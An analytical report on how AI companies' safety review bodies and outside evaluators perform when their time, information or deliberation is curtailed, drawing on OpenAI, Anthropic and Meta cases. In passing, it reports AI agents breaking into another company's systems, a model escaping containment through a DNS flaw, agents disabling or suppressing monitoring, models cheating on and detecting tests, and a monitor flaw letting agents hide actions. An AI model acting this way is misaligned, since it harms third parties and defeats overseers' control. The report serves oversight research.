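# Safety review bodies at AI companies when their time, information or freedom to deliberate is cut

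## What a safety review body does and what can be taken from it

A safety review body at an AI company is a committee, board, advisory group or outside evaluator that judges whether an AI system is safe enough for its next step. A charter or published policy sets out who sits on the body and what it may decide. Those rules can stay unchanged while members get less time, less information, or less freedom to ask questions and disagree. Whether the body can still do its job depends on what the job is and which of these it has lost.

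### From training to release

A frontier model (one at or near the limit of what current AI can do) goes through three broad stages. First, the developer trains it on a very large body of text and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Next, the developer's staff use it for real work, such as writing software. Finally, customers and the public get access. OpenAI calls these stages research, internal deployment and external deployment in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next.

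A single review before release may not be enough, because a model can do harm before users have it. In July 2026, agents (models that act on their own over many steps) that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI argued for an additional checkpoint during training, where developers would need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI treats this as an aspiration and is still working on the rules.

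OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, gives the clearest account of what reviewers look at. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Staff run automated tests on a model and compile a Capabilities Report. The reviewers then decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which can mean experts trying to misuse the model, laboratory studies or tests by outsiders. If the model has crossed a threshold, a second document, the Safeguards Report, sets out the protections and the remaining risk. The reviewers can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the protections insufficient and propose changes. The protections must be in place before deployment for a model at the "High" threshold, and during development for one at "Critical".

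Anthropic relies more on scheduled reports. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective since 8 July, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and the riskier of its internal ones. If it determines between reports that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier models, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Some of the published scrutiny of internal use therefore comes after that use has begun.

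### Who reviews, and with what powers

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is an internal body of company leaders from different departments, and its formal role is to advise. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the members for one-year terms, appoints the chair, and makes every final decision, including whether to accept leftover risk. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, and the framework states that the group has no ability to "filibuster". So if the group has not reached a judgement by the deadline, the project waits only if leadership wants it to.

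Those terms date from April 2025 and appear to be the latest public version. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, still follows the High and Critical thresholds. A separate legal-compliance document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, overlaps with the older policy but does not replace it. In the 2025 wording, the group reviews every deployment within the framework's scope, but in the November 2026 account, OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group.

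The Safety and Security Committee sits above that body. It is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave the committee, together with the full board, the authority to delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. Under the 2025 framework, the committee can also review decisions and require reports, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. However, the committee relies largely on the people it oversees for information. Company leadership briefs it on safety evaluations, and it has regular contact with the safety and security teams.

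Anthropic divides safety review between its Responsible Scaling Officer and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The officer, a member of staff, approves development and deployment decisions based on the risk assessments. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. The officer and the chief executive make the final determination together, then send the decision, the Risk Report and the internal feedback to the board and the trust, so the trust ordinarily learns of a Risk Report decision after it has been made. However, the board and the trust must both approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models are already dangerous. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this requirement as an additional oversight commitment for special cases. Since April 2026 the trust can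 also demand an outside review and must approve the choice of outside reviewers.

Google DeepMind uses councils of senior staff. Its Frontier Safety Framework is the counterpart of the two policies above. In the early 2025 version, an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council are among the bodies that review and approve the company's response when a model reaches a warning threshold. That version does not specify which council acts in a given case.

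The main power of outside evaluators, which the developer does not own, is to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) names four that will have access to some of the company's internal systems and staff: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may include what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

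Anthropic's outside reviewers see a Risk Report with almost no redactions and, subject to confidentiality, may publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. The policy requires outside review only when a report both covers models that can automate AI research and omits information that matters for judging the risk, or when the trust asks for it. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days of receipt, so the comments can arrive 37 days after the board first saw the report. Anthropic intends to move towards finishing the outside review first, but for now even a thorough and candid review can come too late to affect the decision.

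### What a review is for

The obvious function of a safety review body is to find faults. Reviewers read the test results, notice that a test was too easy or that nobody tried an obvious attack, and send the work back. This is probably the most time-consuming part of the job, and it requires the underlying material, not just a summary.

A review also requires someone to weigh the remaining risk against the benefit, answer yes, no or not yet, and take responsibility for that decision. At OpenAI and Anthropic that person is usually an executive, and the reviewers influence the decision through what they tell the executive beforehand.

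A safety review body can deter developers without meeting. A team that expects hard questions runs the tests that might give unwelcome results early, or drops a plan it could not defend. The body can therefore be useful even in a year when it refuses nothing. Because this effect depends on what developers expect, it may last for a while after the reviewers' time is cut, until teams learn that reviewers no longer read submissions in full.

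Finally, a review leaves a record. OpenAI has committed to documenting the reports that reach its advisory group, along with the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may request a summary. If an executive overrules the reviewers, a board, a court or a successor can later see what they warned about. A purely advisory body can leave this record as well as a powerful one can, as long as its members are allowed to write down their disagreement.

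### Time, information and freedom to deliberate

The review window runs from when a review body receives what it needs to judge a system until its deadline to answer. If a company announces a three-week review but delivers the main file in the third week, the window is at most a week. In an invented case, a committee with the right to refuse a release has always had fifteen working days. For the next model, it gets the evaluation file on Thursday evening, and the launch is on Monday. The members read the summary, raise two questions, accept a promise of later answers, and approve the release.

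Frequent safety assessments can become less thorough even when nobody intends to weaken them. In 2024, Anthropic moved from comprehensive assessments every three months to every six. The company explains in the policy's change log that the shorter cycle had led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough testing and better methods.

A committee can have enough time but too little information. Suppose the same committee gets its fifteen days but receives only a slide deck of average scores. In a handful of test runs, the model switched off the software that was monitoring it. The product team considered the transcripts of those runs untypical and left them out, so the committee cannot find the problem in the slides, however long it studies them.

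Freedom to deliberate is a looser category that includes the scope of the review, who chooses the questions, whom the members may talk to, whether they may dissent, and whether anyone outside will read their conclusions. In a third invented case, the committee has its fifteen days and the complete transcripts, but its instructions are to judge the safeguards against chemical weapons. When a member asks about the disabled monitoring, the chair rules the question out of scope. A manager declines to let the committee interview the engineer who ran the test, and the minutes record unanimous approval.

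This last kind of loss can occur outside a review body's meetings. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to its oversight bodies. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argued that the freedom to raise concerns and consult outside experts is itself a safety mechanism, and that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to use it. OpenAI replied, in a statement carried in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising concerns. The letter gives one side of a dispute and does not measure how many people fell silent. The effect it describes is still plausible, because a review body learns much of what it knows from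 staff, and staff can grow cautious without any change to the body's charter.

### What counts as effective

A review body is effective if it leads to better decisions than there would be with no review. A badly weakened body may still meet this standard, but a busy committee with excellent paperwork fails it if every project would have gone the same way without the committee. Such a committee is a nominal body, meaning that it has formal authority (the written right to approve, delay or refuse) but its existence no longer changes decisions.

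Any judgment of whether a review body improves decisions has to count both the approval of systems that a fuller review would have stopped or changed and the needless delay of harmless ones. A weakened body could be worse than none if its approval reassures a board or regulator that would otherwise have examined the system itself.

All of this is hard to observe. Suppose a committee approves forty launches in a row. It may have read nothing, developers may fear it so much that they submit only well-prepared projects, or all forty launches may have been safe to begin with. The approval rate is the same in each case, and nobody can observe how the same launches would have gone without the committee. Severe accidents are rare enough that a good record over a few years proves little. Much of a review body's influence also comes through small conditions agreed in confidence, which leave no public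 trace.

Companies and their auditors tend to check procedure. Anthropic commissions a third-party review about once a year and specifies that it covers procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes. Such a review can catch skipped steps, but it cannot show whether an approval was careful or hurried. When Christiano joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, he went further, writing in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the rest of the world should judge AI developers by externally verifiable behaviour and results.

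### Two views of a curtailed body

Many critics regard a curtailed review as mostly for show. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes this case about OpenAI's four outside evaluators. The company limits their access, in many cases approves the individual team members, and can choose which staff they speak to. The article argues that a truly independent investigation would not give the company under investigation the final say over much of its content. The same reasoning applies to internal committees, because members cannot object to what they have not seen, but their signatures still give the launch unearned credibility.

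The opposing view is that every review has limits, and what matters is that somebody can still stop the project. A body with no deadline could block a project by not acting, which OpenAI's clause about filibusters rules out. There are often legitimate reasons to restrict information, too. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped promising the fully unredacted Risk Report to all regular-clearance staff and instead promised it to at least 200 employees, because some of the material was too sensitive to circulate in a growing company. Reviewers who are short of time can look for the worst faults first. Partial access may also be useful, and thezvi welcomed OpenAI's arrangement as credible people doing valuable work, despite holding that it falls short of what the company's chief executive pledged. OpenAI did pause training and hold back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in 2026, which shows that a developer in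 a hurry can stop, though it doesn't show that a review body was responsible.

Both sides can agree that the written power is worth little unless someone uses it. They disagree about what reviewers do when they know too little to judge, and so about whether formal authority still brings real authority, meaning actual influence over the decision. A committee that has had two days with a file could refuse to approve it until it gets two weeks. If committees usually refuse, cutting their time delays the developer, and the problem soon corrects itself. But if they usually approve and hope for the best, the cut leads to false approvals that nobody could detect by reading the charter.

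## The record of review bodies inside AI companies

A committee that knows too little to judge can refuse to decide until it gets more time, or it can approve anyway. Only a handful of publicly known cases offer evidence of which happens. Most concern OpenAI, because its former executives have testified in court, its staff have talked to reporters and the state of California has sued it. The accounts vary a lot in quality. Some are sworn testimony or a company's own statements, and others are one outlet's summary of another's reporting from anonymous sources.

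### The Deployment Safety Board and the India test

The earliest case is the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft, a major investor in it. Microsoft dates the board's procedures to 2021 and says the two companies agreed on capability thresholds. A model above a threshold had to be reviewed before its first release or its later use in other products. In an October 2023 account of its safety work, OpenAI said the board approved decisions by either company to deploy such models. The board had no role in deciding whether to train them. On paper it was a strong body because both companies needed its approval, whereas OpenAI's later Safety Advisory Group can only advise.

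GPT-4 was the first model to qualify for review. Meanwhile, Microsoft was testing a chatbot for its Bing search engine on users in India. Futurism's *Beta Busted* found that some of them were complaining on Microsoft's own question-and-answer forum by late November 2022, more than two months before the chatbot's Western launch. Their complaints resembled problems Western users would soon report. Microsoft told the magazine that the chat feature had used "earlier models" and that the tests informed its work on the new Bing. Semafor criticised the company for not initially disclosing the India test or what it might have learned there.

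A later New Yorker investigation, as summarised by the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, made the more serious claim that the India test used GPT-4 and that Microsoft ran it against OpenAI's advice and without clearance from the joint board. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored". A Microsoft spokesperson first denied to the New York Times that the test involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that it had.

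The test itself is fairly well established, because Microsoft confirmed it and a company has little reason to admit to such a test falsely. The missing approval and OpenAI's advice rest on the magazine's reporting, and Madhyamam's version is second-hand. If the account is right, the board had no time to review the deployment at all, rather than a shortened window, because a company that needed its approval didn't ask for it. The board apparently had no way to stop a deployment that nobody had submitted.

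The India test is also unusual because it left evidence that a review might have used. Testers complained publicly months before the wider launch. A board that had insisted on a small supervised trial and then on reading the feedback could have seen these complaints, though it is unclear whether it would then have delayed the launch.

### What OpenAI's directors and executives heard

OpenAI's board of directors, which is separate from the Deployment Safety Board, could oversee the approval process only if someone told it when a deployment had skipped that process. According to Madhyamam's summary, chief executive Sam Altman did not mention the India deployment at a board meeting, and director Tasha McCauley learned of it informally afterwards. The summary also states that OpenAI's leadership did not know about the deployment at the time. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI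 had advised against it, unless lower-level staff gave the advice and nobody told the leadership.

More evidence emerged in May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, from a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. In *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no. Harrison Dupré describes the board as reviewing new models before release, which fits the Deployment Safety Board.

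This is better evidence than an anonymous quotation, because Murati took part in the conversation and risked a perjury charge if she lied. It is still one person's recollection of a private exchange, and she now runs a competing AI company. But she doesn't appear to have wanted Altman gone. She testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification when they removed him (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), but the suit was about OpenAI's shift away from its original nonprofit form, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Murati's account of this conversation is right.

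A second witness, the former director Shivon Zilis, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without telling the directors. Zilis now works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so her testimony deserves more caution than Murati's.

If Murati's account is accurate, the bypass she describes required no change to anyone's powers. An executive only had to believe that someone with the right to waive the review had done so. The safety board could not object unless someone told it that a model was about to be released.

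### GPT-4o's testing week

OpenAI had a second structure in place by its next disputed review, in May 2024. MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) describes the version that OpenAI announced in December 2023. A Preparedness team would test each frontier model and score it on four kinds of risk, including cybersecurity and help with weapons. OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored "medium" or lower with its safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it scored "high" or lower. As under the later framework, the Safety Advisory Group would see the team's reports and leadership would decide, but the board of directors could veto the decision.

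GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, was due to launch in May. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's Preparedness team had to fit its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. In Futurism's account of the report, an unnamed person familiar with the matter said that the company had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch" and that "we basically failed at the process". Members of the safety team also told the Post that they had felt pressure to hurry.

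OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process," but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for employees. An unnamed member of the Preparedness team agreed that the schedule had left less time for testing but said the team had completed it. Afterwards, the member said, "we said, 'Let's not do it again.'"

The representative's fuller account, which the Sun Journal carried, gives some reason to take the company's defence seriously. The team saw in April that time would be tight. It began "dry runs" a few weeks before the launch so that it could start testing as soon as the finished model arrived, and it arranged for human evaluators in several cities to stand by, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the newly created Safety Advisory Group in advance. The representative agreed with Murati and other leaders that if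 the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

A review body usually finds it hard to say no because a refusal means cancelling a launch that the company has announced. Here, the fallback meant that a bad result would have led the company to swap one version for another, so a refusal would have been less disruptive and probably easier to make. However, the plan only helped with dangers that the tests could reveal within the week. Dry runs speed up known tests, but they don't give testers time to notice an odd result, design a new test to follow it up and argue with a colleague about what it means.

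The critics and the company agree that the week for testing was short and that the team ran the planned tests. They disagree about whether tests done that quickly were good enough. The sources can't settle this, because the critics were anonymous and the company's defence came partly from a member of the team whose work was in question. The report does establish that the testing schedule had to fit around the launch date.

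### Reorganisation and automation in 2025

In the year after OpenAI released GPT-4o, the people around its review bodies changed more than the rules did. Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, reported in April 2025 that the head of Preparedness had stepped down, less than a year after the company reassigned his predecessor. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter that the company had consolidated all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group and spread the Preparedness team's work across several teams. Sandhini Agarwal had chaired the group for two months. Only two of the executives and staff who joined the Safety and Security Committee when it was created in May 2024 still held the same or similar roles at OpenAI.

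Turnover like this can strengthen a review body. Altman's departure from the committee and the appointment of Zico Kolter, a university professor, as its chair made the committee more independent of management. The spokesperson defended the advisory group's one-year chairmanships as a balance between continuity and fresh perspectives. But an advisory group can only challenge a launch team if its members know what the company promised last time and what happened. One former employee told Obsolete they could never tell what the company had promised or whether it had done it, because safety procedures were so "siloed". The article's criticism comes from anonymous former staff, but OpenAI confirmed the reorganisation on the record. The company denied that testing had become less rigorous, a dispute that also involved outside testers of its o3 model.

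OpenAI explains in its 2025 framework that it can now release better models more often and therefore needs evaluations that scale, with occasional deeper checks to confirm that the quick ones still work. This is sensible if the deeper checks happen often enough. But more frequent releases also put pressure on reviewers. If a committee reviews five times as many models with the same membership, it has a fifth of the time for each, even if its official deadline stays the same.

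In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported, from internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments for changes to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Human reviewers had previously checked such changes for privacy problems, harm to minors and the spread of harmful content, and a product team needed their approval before launch. Under the plan, the team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases receive an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements. The team would then confirm for itself that it had met them. Human review would still be possible, but not the default.

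Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that human experts would still handle novel and complex issues. According to NPR's documents, the company was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. The documents are good evidence of what Meta planned in spring 2025 but provide little evidence of what it did afterwards. The case is also only a partial parallel, because the reviews covered product features rather than the dangerous capabilities of frontier models.

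Meta's defence has some force, because most product changes are harmless and reviewing trivial ones leaves less time for the rest. Its weakness is that if the product team decides whether its project is novel enough to need human review, the people with the strongest interest in a fast launch control which projects the reviewers see. A team acting in good faith can also misjudge this, because the risks that most need a second opinion are often the ones its own members haven't thought of.

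### The undertakings to the attorneys general

In October 2025 OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee gained some outside protection. OpenAI was restructuring its business, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, could have opposed the plan. To avoid that, OpenAI made commitments to them, several of which concern the committee.

The committee stays with the nonprofit foundation. It can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even when the company's own rules would allow the release. Its chair may not sit on the for-profit company's board but may observe the board's meetings and receive the same safety information as its directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

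These terms are stronger evidence of formal authority than anything in the earlier cases. They are public commitments to state officials, so OpenAI can't drop them as easily as it could revise its own policies. They also address the committee's access to information, which, in the company's earlier descriptions of the committee, depended largely on management's goodwill. But none of the terms guarantees the committee a minimum time for review.

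The undertakings took effect too recently to have much of a record, but OpenAI's behavior can be examined for the following year, when it faced its most serious safety incidents so far.

### Pauses and a cancelled release in 2026

The first dispute of 2026 was over whether OpenAI had followed its written rules. In February a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex had broken SB 53, a Californian law that requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first that OpenAI placed in the High category for cybersecurity. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The allegation and denial do little to settle whether OpenAI complied, but because the rules were published, outsiders could check the release against them without knowing what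 the reviewers had said.

OpenAI's response after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July is stronger evidence in the company's favour. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that by 18 August OpenAI had paused certain frontier workloads that could run code or reach the internet, slowed the pace of testing and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

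OpenAI had also paused internal work on a forthcoming model called Astra on 7 August, after internal evaluations suggested that it might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the highest in the company's 2025 framework. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model that meets this threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused the work without waiting for a firm finding. This looks like a written safety rule working roughly as intended, on a model of obvious commercial importance.

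OpenAI stopped a second time in September, after a model in training exploited a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and got limited access to the internet. According to IT之家's Chinese-language report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It accepted an expensive halt when it could have patched the flaw and continued, which suggests that speed was not its only concern.

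The pauses are less informative about review bodies. A safety review is supposed to catch dangers beforehand, but the July and September pauses followed failures, and OpenAI learned of the July attack from Hugging Face. Only the Astra pause clearly began with a test result instead of an incident.

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a later version of the same model, to the public comes closer. The company announced it in late September 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorization, or for how it told users about its work. Jain described a trade-off between a lazy model, which stops at every obstacle, and one that pushes on but may do things nobody authorized. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than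 earlier models.

Unlike in the other cases, the problem here came to light before the release, the reason was specific, and the fault sounds modest compared with a break-in at another company. OpenAI also had a real benefit to weigh against the fault. A company that approved every finished product would have called the model an improvement and launched it.

It is much less clear who made the decision. Jain's statement refers to the company's standards, and OpenAI's post of 18 November cites GPT-6.1 Astra in its opening lines as an example of a model it held back. Neither passage names the Safety Advisory Group, the Safety and Security Committee or any individual as the decision-maker. The written rules don't settle the question either, because the model could have been held back in several ways. Its developers may never have asked for approval, leadership may have accepted a recommendation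 from the advisory group against release, or the committee may have used its power to halt a launch that leadership wanted.

If the committee blocked a launch over management's objections, this would be the clearest known example of an AI company's review body using real authority. If the safety staff and leadership agreed from the start that the model wasn't ready, the review bodies may have contributed nothing on the day, though knowing they would ask questions may have helped earlier. The public statements are consistent with both accounts.

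### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* attributes the Hugging Face attack to a culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. It alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped the testing environment. The complaint's introduction does not specify which policies OpenAI allegedly broke.

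IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that no court has ruled on these allegations. The state is suing for public nuisance and for unfair competition, which covers misleading statements and unlawful business practices. It wants court orders, civil penalties and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct. Neither claim is for a breach of the 2025 undertakings, so the case may end without a finding on whether the Safety and Security Committee could do its job.

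In its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that the figure comes from the company's own reports to the attorney general and does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The figure may also partly reflect better detection, since a company that looks harder for such incidents will find more of them.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that California's suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said that since July OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. He also said it had engaged constructively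 with the attorney general's office, though the state disputes this. OpenAI had earlier called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and promised to spend significantly more on its ability to intervene quickly when a model misbehaves (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*).

KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. This resembles the complaint of the three researchers whom the company dismissed in October, and neither claim has been tested. There is firmer evidence that OpenAI had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important, because the company admitted this after the attack, according to the same report. Some people inside the company therefore knew what better monitoring would involve before it was in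 place. The report doesn't say whether anyone raised this with a review body, or what happened if they did.

### Reviews before each stage

Two days after California sued, OpenAI published its account of the safety reviews between research, internal deployment and external deployment. The post shows that reviewers consider a different question at each one.

During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust the model's behaviour enough to rely on it, so the main question is whether the model can escape containment. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, inside virtual machines and network barriers, and has teams of its strongest models look for a way through. IT之家 reports that during internal deployment, employees can connect the model to resources including the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems. Containment then offers less protection,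 so reviewers must judge whether the model's behaviour, the monitoring and the remaining controls together justify the access.

OpenAI has also built ways to limit the damage from a wrong approval. It designed its monitoring to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and IT之家 reports that a "Control Room" can stop further model outputs in research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. These tools could make a hurried review less dangerous by letting the company reverse an approval quickly, but they could also become an excuse to hurry, on the assumption that someone will catch the reviewers' mistakes. A lot of harm can happen in half an hour, and according to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October that it had found internally deployed agents that could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

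The post gives less detail on who conducts the reviews. It states that determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. This could mean that the group reviews important determinations and skips routine ones, or that another team makes the determinations and consults the group when it chooses to. On the second reading, review is compulsory but the group's part in it is optional, which is weaker than the 2025 framework's blanket requirement.

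A blog post is a poor guide to a company's legal or internal obligations, and one word in it is weak evidence of them. OpenAI also admits that the new requirements slow its releases, which a purely cosmetic process would not do. The company could settle the question most simply by publishing, for each stage, who made the determination, whether the advisory group saw it and how long the group had to review it.

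### Gaps in the record

These cases all became public for reasons unrelated to how typical they were. Murati testified because Musk sued, and the GPT-4o story came out because several people were unhappy enough to talk to a reporter. The Wall Street Journal broke the news of the GPT-6.1 Astra decision, which gave OpenAI a strong incentive to explain it as a sign of high standards. The 18 November post came out while the company faced new legal challenges.

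The resulting bias hides both reviews that worked and failures that nobody noticed. A committee that quietly obtains another week of testing produces no news. Neither does a committee that, for example, runs out of time, approves the model and never learns that it overlooked something. There is also no total number of release decisions to compare the known cases with. A few disputed reviews in four years would be a poor record if OpenAI had made ten serious release decisions, but a fairly good one if it had made several hundred.

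The record is also mostly about OpenAI, and the Meta case concerns another kind of review. This section includes no comparable account of a rushed internal review at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Their reviewers may have had enough time, or their disputes may have stayed inside the companies. Ranking OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on this evidence would mostly measure how much has leaked from each.

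Even a complete set of cases would not show what a longer review would have found. GPT-4o's testers had a week. With a month, they might have produced the same scores under less stress, or someone might have tried an attack in the third week that nobody had thought of in the first. To find out, OpenAI would have had to give the same model to two equally skilled teams with different deadlines, keep them from talking to each other, and compare their results.

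## The record of outside evaluators of AI companies

Outside evaluators leave a better record than internal committees do. They usually publish something, and they often state how long they had, what the company withheld and which questions they couldn't answer. These statements are the closest available substitute for an experiment in which two teams test the same model under different deadlines. They need careful reading, because evaluators have a reason to complain if they want more access, but also to soften their complaints because they rely on the companies for future work.

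### How long testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release but only days with o3, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. A person who had tested GPT-4 said that a concerning capability was discovered only after two months. OpenAI denied that its testing had become less rigorous. If the tester's account is right, a review of a few days would have missed that capability in GPT-4. The o3 testers may have got more done per day, though, because by 2025 they could reuse tests that GPT-4's testers had to invent.

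More testers were making the same complaint by July 2026. Some reported in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they got days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Researchers also often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the company caps how much they can use it. A cap makes a short window worse, because a test that needs 100,000 answers would take at least ten days if the cap allowed 10,000 a day.

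Testing is also getting slower. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluator METR, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when they are being evaluated, so testers can rely less on a good score and have to check how the model got it. Chan attributed the short testing periods to evaluators' dependence on voluntary access: "you have to stay on their good side." The article doesn't give the number of affected tests or name the companies that shortened them, so it is better evidence of a common complaint than of a measured trend.

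OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives a clearer example of what extra time can do. It describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer for its user. The centre's team found two flaws and at first considered them useless to an attacker because the product's other protections stood in the way. On further analysis, the team found that an attacker could get round those protections by also hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. A team that had to report after its first look would have called both flaws harmless. OpenAI had already released the product, so this team had no launch date to meet.

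Evaluators can also avoid launch deadlines by scheduling their reviews separately from product releases. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR argued that testing just before release does little about the theft of a model, and nothing about a model that misbehaves during training or internal use. A year later, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR spent a month assessing the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including their chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). No product launch depended on finishing the review, though a month is a short time to assess four companies.

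Even one outside evaluator can find a lot in a few weeks. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI ran a similar pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026 with one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers also found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the researchers it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

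These two exercises are good evidence that a short outside review is worth having, because the reviewers found flaws that the companies' own security staff had missed. But they do little to show that the systems are now safe. If one or two newcomers can find several serious faults in three weeks, they would probably find more in a fourth.

### Six days at OpenAI

The most detailed account of a restricted outside review is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which describes the reviewers' working conditions in as much detail as their findings. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, then of Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026.

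The original plan allowed the investigators two days on OpenAI's premises, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. In their first report, they questioned how OpenAI had put the data together, and the company invited them back for two days in early August. In their second report, they noted that the data was incomplete. OpenAI then invited them back again in mid-August, bringing the total to six days, and supplied a much larger dataset. The investigators got more time and information by putting the gaps in writing, although OpenAI was free to refuse.

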